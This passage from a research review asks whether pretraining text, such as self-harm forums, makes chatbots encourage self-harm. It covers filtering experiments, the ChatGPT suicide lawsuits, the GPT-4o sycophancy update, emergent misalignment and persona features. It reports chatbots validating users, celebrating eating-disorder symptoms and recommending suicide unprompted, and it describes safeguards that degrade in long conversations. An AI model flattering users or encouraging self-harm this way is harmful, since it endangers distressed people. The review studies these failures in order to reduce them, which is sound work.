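| 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it discarded 39% of the text and made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of the drop in recognition came from statements that people had written to fool classifiers. On the hardest set of these statements, the recognition score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The opposite filter, which removed the 8% of text least likely to be toxic, improved recognition by 1.4% and raised toxic output by 15.6%.

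Longpre and colleagues did not test removing the same amount of text at random, so part of the loss might come from training on less text. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because another of their filters, which removed low-quality pages, improved recognition even when it discarded more than half of C4. This filter also made the models' output more toxic, although it was not designed to affect toxicity.

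These figures have two weaknesses. The team used Perspective API both to choose the pages and to grade the output, which favours the filter, and trained only one model per setting.

For self-harm, weaker recognition could matter as much as the drop in harmful output. Goel and colleagues found that chatbots gave risky replies mainly by overlooking a user's disclosure or refusing to engage with it. If a self-harm filter had similar effects, the chatbot might encourage self-harm less often but also miss more signs that a user was in danger.

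In separate experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, which is closer to removing a forum, although none of the sources was a harmful community. Removing the books (about 7% of the text) reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while removing the Common Crawl pages (about 27%) reduced it by only 2.1%. Removing Wikipedia (about 2%) increased it by 4.2%. A source's size therefore doesn't predict its effect, and removing a harmless source can make a model worse. Removing a group of "social" sources, such as chat logs, subtitles and Hacker News, changed toxic output by 0.4%, which is too little to distinguish from chance with one model.

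### Filtering without rewriting

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reduced the share of harmful requests a model complied with from 38.8% to 8.4% by changing the pretraining data in several ways. Filtering on its own made the model less safe.

They first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model following a prompt gave each page one score, and a smaller classifier trained on pages scored by GPT-4o-mini gave another. They used the higher score to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. Under the prompt, a page scores 3 for briefly mentioning self-harm and 4 for encouraging it.

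They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus. Every model went through the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and afterward all of them refused almost every harmful request. The differences in the table appeared only after they trained the models further on school mathematics problems, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo safety training. Each row adds to the one above it, except the second, which replaces the first.

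| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals written from pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

In the last step, the team labelled harmful passages by inserting a warning tag throughout them during pretraining. This let them steer the finished model away from continuations likely to produce the tag, and the rate fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when they introduced the tags only in post-training.

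Filtering alone raised the rate by five percentage points. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never exposed to unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the increase may be due to chance. But the increase fits the later finding by Sam and colleagues that a base model trained only on safe pages was the most likely to complete harmful requests.

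The later improvements did not come from filtering either. The rewritten pages, about 100 billion tokens, both put the sensitive subjects back into the corpus and explained what was harmful about them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. General ability was little affected. The average score on nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the unfiltered model, 42.7% with filtering alone and 42.9% with all the added text. The main drawback was the computation needed to score and rewrite the pages.

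The filter was also very broad. It kept only pages with a score of 0, so under the team's prompt it should have removed pages that merely mention self-harm as well as those that encourage it. The result is therefore evidence about removing a wide range of difficult subjects, and provides little evidence about removing only encouragement.

### Dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Ignorance* to remove factual knowledge. They wanted models that lacked biological knowledge relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal.

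"Deep Ignorance" used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then removed every page that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For the final stage of pretraining, which uses higher-quality text, it also tested a less strict filter that used a classifier to check the flagged pages. This filter removed 5.0% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.4% for the word list alone. The study then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed text with other text so that every model trained on the same amount.

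On multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model trained with the gentler filter scored 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. When the models could not compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On a broad test of general knowledge, the gentler filter lowered the score only from 45.7% to 44.7%. Running this filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

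O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been removed. These models recovered much less of the knowledge than models protected only by post-training.

However, the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore use a forum page it reads while answering a user, even if its developer had removed the whole forum from the pretraining corpus.

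O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering succeeded here but not in Safety Pretraining. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but it can learn to be rude or to go along with harmful requests from many kinds of text, because neither requires such facts. They tested this explanation on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of which had been trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and was considerably easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance. Because the test covered only two small models, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

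Encouraging self-harm can involve both practical assistance and approval. A chatbot needs specialised knowledge to give some kinds of practical assistance, but not to tell a distressed person that their plan makes sense. Filtering might therefore reduce a chatbot's ability to assist without making it less likely to express approval. Even the effect on assistance is uncertain, because medical and news pages that a filter keeps may contain some of the same information.

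### Single tokens

*Deep Ignorance* removed whole pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that removing single tokens was far more effective than removing whole pages at slowing the learning of medical text. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show them. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu.

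A classifier first labelled every token as medical or not. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The main advantage of filtering tokens is that it removes less ordinary text. The researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep.

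The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, removing harmful text made models worse at recognising it or harder to make safe. This difference fits O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, since medicine is mostly knowledge.

A chatbot needs to do more than refuse when people ask about self-harm. When the filtered models were asked common health questions, another language model judged their answers about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and about ten times less correct. The experiment was designed to produce this drop in quality, but it would be a serious fault in a chatbot that people ask about an eating disorder.

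### Writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence that filtering can change a tendency, and not just knowledge. The researchers used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, along with pages that mention other intelligent non-human beings negatively, such as murderous computers in science fiction. The lists flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the models had 6.9 billion parameters, and other pages replaced the removed ones. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors.

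The team then asked the base models what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. Filtering lowered the share of harmful choices from 45% to 31% on questions drawn from articles, and from 40% to 22% on questions drawn from textbooks. Random answers would be harmful 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model only weakly preferred acceptable behaviour.

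This result limits how widely the explanation from O'Brien and colleagues applies, because choosing between two actions requires little precise knowledge. But the result comes from base models answering multiple-choice questions. A filter might change which option a model picks but have less effect on what it writes in a long conversation.

Adding text reduced harmful choices more than removing it did. When the researchers left the corpus unfiltered and added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, amounting to about 1% of the data, harmful choices fell to 9% on the article questions. Many of these documents described situations like those in the questions, which made the test easier. Yet harmful choices also fell to 6% on the textbook questions, for which the team had written no documents. Filtering the corpus as well made little further difference. The changes to the training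 data lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by at most four percentage points.

The benefit persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It also did better than the filtered model.

If self-harm works in a similar way, adding examples of people responding well to someone in distress might protect users more than removing harmful forums from the corpus. No experiment has tested this. The invented documents described how AI systems behave, so a model might apply them to itself more readily than it would apply posts by members of a support group. Still, the possibility makes it more important to know what a self-harm filter would remove along with the harmful pages.

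### What developers say they filter

Outsiders know little about how companies filter the training data for commercial chatbots. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets. They found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out, including word lists, lists of blocked websites, toxicity classifiers and human review.

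Newer reports tend to be vaguer than older ones. Google's Gemini report says its developers "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". The report on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, mentions rules and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality text. Neither statement mentions self-harm. The survey found no description of harm filtering in the reports on several other models, including GPT-4, an early version of Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

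O'Brien and colleagues cite later statements from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that do mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None of the statements specifies precisely what the company removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Both reviews date from 2025, and developers may have published more since then. But a general statement that a company filters harmful content does not show whether its filter looks for self-harm encouragement.

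### What broad filters take away

Supportive and harmful communities write about the same subjects in much the same words. A filter that removes all text on these subjects would therefore delete some of the best available examples of how to respond to a person in distress, as well as first-hand accounts that medical guidelines can't replace.

This is the strongest objection to broad filtering, but how much it matters in practice is unknown. None of the studies in this section measured how much writing about support or recovery a filter removes, or tested how removing it changes the support a chatbot gives users. The closest evidence is about how filters treat text about different groups of people.

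Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to five samples of about 100,000 Common Crawl documents each and counted the sentences about named people that each filter removed. The list of sexual and obscene words that C4's developers used removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of the sentences naming Western women and 0.3% of those naming Western men. Perspective API removed about 0.1% for every group.

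They conclude that filtering affects women most. This is true of most of the filters that target harmful text, but the two quality filters, which removed far more, affected men more. One removed 33% of the sentences naming Western women and 45% of those naming Western men. Anyone assessing the effect on vulnerable groups therefore has to consider all of a developer's filters together.

In a June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four pretraining filters on Common Crawl text and examined the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. Of these sentences, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men.

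Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). They would have kept 16 others because they were first-person testimony. A toxicity classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, and one student objected that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information.

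The 88.5% figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two students cannot represent the range of opinion about what is harmful. A sentence can also seem harmless on its own when the rest of the page is harmful.

The students' reasons are still relevant because recovery writing is largely testimony and practical information. It also often describes bodies. Lists of sexual words are known to catch harmless mentions of body parts, so filtering with one could remove a frank account of recovery.

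### Finer labels

Better filters might address these objections. A classifier could separate pages that promote self-harm from pages that only discuss it, as the labels in *Towards Safer Pretraining* do. The scoring prompt from Maini and colleagues makes a similar distinction between mentioning self-harm and encouraging it. A developer could remove only pages with a score of 4 or 5, but Maini and colleagues did not train a model on a corpus filtered this way.

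The labels might not be good enough. The prompt assigns a 3 to brief mentions without detail, which leaves no obvious score for a long, detailed account of someone's own illness and recovery. Language models also make strange mistakes with prompts of this kind. Maini and colleagues tried one model that gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, partly for a "suggestion of self-harm", and rejected it because it rated too many harmless pages as unsafe.

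Labeling individual tokens could preserve even more text. If one member of a support forum posted something harmful, a developer could remove that passage and keep the rest of the thread. The experiments on medicine show that this works when the unwanted text has its own subject and vocabulary. But text that encourages self-harm shares both with text that supports recovery, and the same words of praise can congratulate someone on recovering or on becoming more ill.

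*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also reports that inaccurate classifiers can still work if developers set them to flag more tokens and use enough computing power in pretraining. Flagging more tokens is a reasonable tradeoff for medicine, but for self-harm the additional tokens would probably include much of the support and recovery writing that finer labels are meant to protect.

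Rewriting is another way to keep information that a filter would delete. *Safety Pretraining* uses prompts to rewrite sensitive pages as texts such as a podcast for schoolchildren or a conversation between a parent and a child. This could preserve facts about an illness, but a first-person account of living with it would lose much of its character, along with its value as an example of how people in that situation speak.

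Finer labels could therefore plausibly answer the objection, but this has not yet been tested. A convincing test would compare a broad self-harm filter with a narrow one by measuring how often the resulting chatbots encourage self-harm and how well they support people who disclose it.

### A category of text and a single community

If a chatbot trained without pages that promote self-harm encouraged self-harm much less often, this would show that the behaviour depended on that category of text, but not that it depended on any particular forum.

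The web audit's corrected estimate was that about 0.6% of Common Crawl's pages promote self-inflicted harm, which would be roughly 13 million pages in an archive of 2.16 billion. A forum with 10,000 pages in the archive would supply less than 0.1% of them, even if all its pages promoted self-harm. The rest would come from other forums and many kinds of ordinary website.

The filter's success would not show how much the forum contributed. The forum might have added nothing to what the model learned from other pages, as in the two-forum example, or it might have contributed a great deal if its members expressed the same attitudes unusually clearly or persuasively.

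If a model still encouraged self-harm after its pretraining data was filtered, that would not rule out the forum as the source. The labelling prompt in the web audit found about 83% of the pages that specialists considered harmful. At that rate, 1,700 of the forum's 10,000 pages would stay in the corpus. Polite encouragement might also be harder to detect than the average harmful page. The filter would also keep threads that seem harmless on their own but could still teach a model something about how members treat one another.

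To measure one forum's effect, researchers would have to remove all pages from its web address, regardless of content. Longpre and colleagues removed groups of sources from the Pile in this way. The smallest group made up 1.2% of the text, about 2,600 times the forum's share of the archive in this example, and the effect of removing it was already too small to distinguish from chance.

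## Deployed chatbots and causes outside pretraining

Filtering experiments change a model's pretraining data and keep the rest of its training the same. When a chatbot encourages self-harm in a real conversation, the causes may also include its post-training, instructions from a company or user, and the conversation itself. Most of the public evidence about deployed chatbots concerns these other causes.

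### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They blame design choices that they believe make users dependent on ChatGPT, such as its memory of earlier conversations, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also argue that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have used the same technology to block conversations about self-harm.

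OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It argued that the teenager had broken ChatGPT's terms of use, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Many similar suits have followed. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers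 expected at least 50. In August, the court appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

A separate federal suit blames ChatGPT's design and a lack of warnings for another user's suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to make it wait for the state cases to finish, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a wider range of alleged wrongdoing, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

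A verdict would not establish where ChatGPT's replies came from, because the courts can decide whether the replies contributed to a death and whether OpenAI is liable without knowing which training text shaped the replies. The allegations described here concern design, safeguards and warnings, not forums in the pretraining data. The suits could still produce useful evidence, because each side has to hand over relevant documents before trial. If records of ChatGPT's post-training became public, they would help test several of the explanations below.

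### Training that rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an unusually well-documented case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw the problem within two days and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

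OpenAI post-trains its models on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept excessive agreement in check.

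An invented example shows how this can happen. A user wants to end a long friendship over a small quarrel. One reply agrees, and another suggests waiting a day. The main signal gives the agreeing reply 0.4 and the cautious one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.9 and 0.5. If w is the weight of user feedback, the total is

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

With w = 0.1, the agreeing reply scores 0.45 and the cautious one 0.68. With w = 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.60, so training favours agreement. The agreeing reply overtakes the cautious one when w passes about 0.43, even though each signal's scores for the two replies stay the same.

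A model trained this way on many prompts could learn to agree with users in general. It might then agree with a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or describes disordered eating as an achievement, even if no training example concerned self-harm.

One reported test points in that direction. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated a symptom, which it supplied. The reply encouraged self-harm, but the user had asked for it directly. The article doesn't report how the earlier version answered the same request, so it is unclear whether the update made such replies more common or ChatGPT was already giving them.

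The evidence that post-training caused the broader change is stronger. OpenAI says that each update of this kind involves new post-training, and the problem went away when the company restored the earlier version. However, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI doesn't say at which stage it added the fresher data. It calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training a version with only the thumbs-up signal removed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announces remedies that include changes to training techniques and to the standing instructions ChatGPT receives.

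OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. They covered questions about suicide, but no test that could delay a release measured excessive agreement. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### A model trained to answer everything

OpenAI has also published a case in which post-training apparently led a model to encourage suicide. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that the company uses for internal tests. Its developers left examples of refusals out of its post-training and then rewarded it for answering every request, including requests about self-harm.

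The team gave this model 44 prompts that might draw out malicious or unethical replies, and 7% of its replies met their definition. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Training the model to comply with harmful requests apparently also led it to give harmful advice that users hadn't asked for.

Further training on harmless datasets written by people sometimes increased the rate of harmful replies, as much as tripling it. The additional harmful replies were mostly of the same kinds as before.

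This experiment is closer to the subject than most on toxicity, because the replies themselves encouraged suicide. Wang and colleagues attribute the replies to the helpful-only training, but they did not test this by retraining the model without the self-harm requests. They also did not look for the pretraining text from which the model learned what such a recommendation looks like. The public never used this model, so its failure rate does not apply to ChatGPT.

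### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post, "Helping people when they need it most", about safeguards it wanted to improve. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

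The model's parameters don't change during a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the earlier messages again, up to a maximum length, and predicts a reply that fits all of them. Early in the conversation, post-training strongly influences that prediction because the situation resembles the post-training examples. After hundreds of messages, the text contains a long record of how the user and chatbot talk to each other. If the chatbot has agreed with the user throughout, another agreeing reply fits that record well. A conversation this long may also be unlike anything in post-training, if most of the examples there were short.

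Evidence on other harms supports part of this explanation. Vetter and colleagues cite work in which narrow examples in a prompt, with no further training, made models behave harmfully in unrelated areas.

OpenAI's acknowledgement carries weight because the company can examine real conversations, but the post gives no failure rates. Without them, it is hard to separate a weakening safeguard from simple repetition. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of risky messages, regardless of when they arrive. The chance of at least one failure in 200 such messages is

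1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Long conversations would then contain most of the failures even though the safeguard never weakened. To test whether it weakens, researchers could send the same message at the start of a conversation and after hundreds of other messages, and compare how often the model encourages self-harm. Because the same model would answer both times, any difference would come from the conversation.

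### Characters that users write

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created. A creator writes a greeting and a description of the character's personality, and can add sample dialogue. In November 2024, the news site Futurism reported that the service hosted characters that promoted eating disorders, including some presented as coaches.

Persona instructions influence replies much as the earlier messages in a long conversation do. The service places the creator's description of the character before the user's first message, and the model predicts what that character would say next. If the description presents a strict coach who approves of extreme dieting, approving replies are the most likely continuation. The same model might give supportive replies if the description presented a supportive character.

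The description therefore seems to be the immediate cause of such a character's attitude. Researchers could test this by sending a character the same messages with and without the sentences in its description that set the attitude. No one appears to have published this comparison for the characters that Futurism found.

A character description a few sentences long can't supply everything the character says, so the model has to fill in the tone, the vocabulary and the reactions to each message from what it learned in training. Pro-ana forums would be one obvious source, along with novels, news reports, memoirs and clinical case studies. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, examples in the prompt captured a community's voice less well than fine-tuning did. A model trained on little text of this kind might likewise play a pro-ana coach less convincingly, but it could still express approval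 of disordered eating.

### How pretraining could still contribute

Post-training, long conversations and personas all affect the behavior of a model that has already learned from its pretraining text, so evidence for one of these causes is not evidence against a contribution from a forum. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train four chatbots, one for each combination of pretraining data with or without the forum and training with or without a strong reward for agreement.

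| Forum in pretraining | Strong reward for agreement | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% |
| Yes | No | 0.2% |
| No | Yes | 0.2% |
| No | No | 0.2% |

The first chatbot's harmful replies depend on both the forum and the reward, since removing either one prevents nearly all of them. An investigator who compared only the first two chatbots would correctly identify the reward as a cause, but would be wrong to conclude that the forum didn't matter. If the third chatbot had also given harmful replies 2% of the time, the reward would have been enough without the forum.

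Emergent misalignment is the best-studied example of later training that seems to draw on something the model had already learned. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang and colleagues extended the result to bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any single area made the model broadly harmful. For instance, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested crimes to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers made the model slightly more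 harmful than obviously wrong ones did.

Models trained on a mix of correct and subtly incorrect health advice showed some misalignment once a quarter of the answers were incorrect. The effect was also easy to reverse. After 35 short training steps on secure code, a model that had become misaligned through insecure code gave misaligned replies about 0.1% of the time.

Such a quick change in both directions suggests that the fine-tuning did not teach the model each harmful behaviour separately. The six thousand training answers about cars contained nothing about robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad car advice in the training answers more likely, and it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

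None of these experiments measured self-harm encouragement on its own. Only about 9% of the 44 test prompts came from vulnerable users. The models' malicious replies were also often crude, unlike the warm approval that members of a pro-ana forum might give each other.

### The "toxic persona" feature

To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features. At the middle layer of the model, it approximates the activity x for each token as

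x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature for the current token. The autoencoder had about 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active at a time, so researchers could examine the few that mattered for a given reply.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model's activity, then applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features whose strength on the test prompts rose most after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity while it wrote. Ten features strongly affected misalignment.

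A "toxic persona" feature was the most effective. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less harmful. In public web text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat records, it was active on prompts telling a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona, which suggests that persona instructions and harmful fine-tuning can act on the same part of a model.

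The steering experiments show that the feature can cause harmful replies, but not that it caused the helpful-only model's suicide recommendations or any reply in the lawsuits. The feature also stayed largely inactive when the team fine-tuned models on flawed answers written by people. Those models gave harmful replies mainly when they had become incoherent.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Features selected for their apparent meaning caused more misalignment than random features from the same list. Harmful fine-tuning also weakened features related to crisis response and empathetic language. A model could therefore become more dangerous to a distressed user by responding less supportively, even if it has not become more likely to encourage self-harm.

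### Text that activates a feature and text that created it

Even the documents that activate a feature most strongly may have played no part in teaching it to the model, because researchers measure activation in a finished model and can do so with any text. For example, a feature for recipes would respond to a pancake recipe written after training ended, even though that recipe cannot have helped create the feature.

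Wang and colleagues interpreted their features using public collections of web text and chats. They note that this web text differs from the pretraining text they used to train the autoencoder. The documents they display may or may not have been in GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

Even when a document was in the training data, activation and influence are different quantities. Let a(q, θ) be the strength of the feature on a test prompt q, and let m be a training document. The activation of the document itself is

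a(m, θ)

whereas the effect of giving that document slightly more weight in training is approximately

−∇a(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

This is the influence function from earlier, with the feature's strength in place of the reply's log-probability. Suppose a villain's speech activates the feature strongly, but the model already predicts the speech perfectly after training on a thousand similar ones. The gradient of the loss on the speech is then zero, so the speech's estimated influence is also zero. A page that activates the feature less strongly could have a larger effect if the model predicts it badly and its gradient changes the feature.

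Vetter and colleagues tested how well activation indicates a document's influence on a feature. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the feature most. In 21 cases the feature became stronger on the test prompts, as expected. But pretraining had already formed the features before this fine-tuning, and Vetter and colleagues state that their method doesn't establish which documents formed them.

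If researchers found a feature that was active whenever a chatbot encouraged self-harm, and posts from a pro-suicide forum activated it most strongly, they would have good reason to investigate the forum. But the model might have learned the feature from novels and news reports, and the posts might activate it because they share a theme with those texts.

### Tracing an internal part to its training text

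*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates which documents helped to form a single part of a model, such as one attention head, and checks the estimate by retraining. The method applies the influence function to that part's parameters, using a measure of how well the part does its job instead of a reply's probability.

They applied it mainly to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. They trained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters and focused on the part of training when these heads develop, because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation.

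They then repeated that stretch of training without the highest-scoring examples, which made up at most 10% of the total. The heads developed more slowly or remained weaker, while leaving out the same number of random examples made almost no difference. Repeating the high-scoring examples sped up the heads' development. Unlike a list of activating documents, these results are evidence that the heads' development depended on those examples.

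Many of the highest-scoring examples were repetitive code, tables and mathematical markup, and some were meaningless repeated strings. It makes sense that such text would train the heads that copy patterns, but few people would have guessed that it also helps a model learn from examples in a prompt, an ability that weakened and strengthened along with those heads. The text behind a harmful tendency could be just as hard to guess from its subject.

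The models retrained without the high-scoring examples still eventually developed induction heads about as strong as those in the other models. The heads kept growing even when the team ignored 95% of the examples in the chosen stretch. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads arise from the training text as a whole, and that the influential examples mainly determine how quickly they form.

If a feature for encouraging self-harm developed the way an induction head does, removing a forum might only delay it. However, an induction head helps predict almost any text, so nearly every document helps to form it. A feature specific to one community's way of talking would be useful on far fewer pages, and removing those pages might weaken it permanently. Nobody appears to have tested this. Chen and colleagues give only illustrative examples for features from sparse autoencoders. For models with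 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they list influential text but did no retraining.

The method also counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen part, so the score leaves out any effect the document had by changing earlier parts of the network that feed into it. A character trait probably depends on many parts working together, so this omission could matter more for a persona than for a single attention head.

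### Tracing a post-trained reply to pretraining text

Attributing a deployed chatbot's reply to pretraining data also requires accounting for post-training. Ordinary influence scores use one set of parameters, but the pretraining documents shaped the base model, and the reply comes from a model with different parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a score that connects the reply to the pretraining documents despite this difference.

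They assume that fine-tuning lowers the loss on its own examples while keeping the parameters close to those of the base model. Let θ₀ be the base model's parameters and θ₁ the fine-tuned model's. Then θ₁ minimises

L_fine(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where L_fine is the average loss on the fine-tuning examples and α sets the strength of the pull towards the base model. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

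∇L_fine(θ₁) + α(θ₁ − θ₀) = 0

Differentiating with respect to θ₀ shows how much of a small change in the base model survives fine-tuning:

dθ₁/dθ₀ = α(H_fine + αI)⁻¹

Here H_fine is the curvature matrix of L_fine, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this by the effect of a pretraining document m on the base model gives the multi-stage influence on a reply, apart from the constant factor α, which doesn't change the ranking of documents:

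I(m) = −∇f(θ₁)ᵀ (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ H₀⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ₀)

H₀ is the curvature matrix of the pretraining loss, and f is again the reply's log-probability.

With a single parameter and α = 1, a change keeps 1/(H_fine + 1) of its original size. If the fine-tuning examples don't constrain the parameter, H_fine is 0 and the whole change survives. If H_fine is 3, a quarter survives, and if it is 99, 1% does. A forum's effect would therefore fade most where post-training contains many relevant examples, and it might survive better in situations that post-training rarely covers, such as a user describing an eating disorder in a community's slang.

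Bao and colleagues checked the assumption that fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. In two pairs of models, the distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the size of the base weights. They then used questions for BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, to test whether the score could find sentences that state a fact. With suitable settings, the score did better than keyword search and ordinary influence scores but was still far from finding every source. Most of its advantage over ordinary influence scores disappeared with a stronger damping term, a constant that stabilises the calculation.

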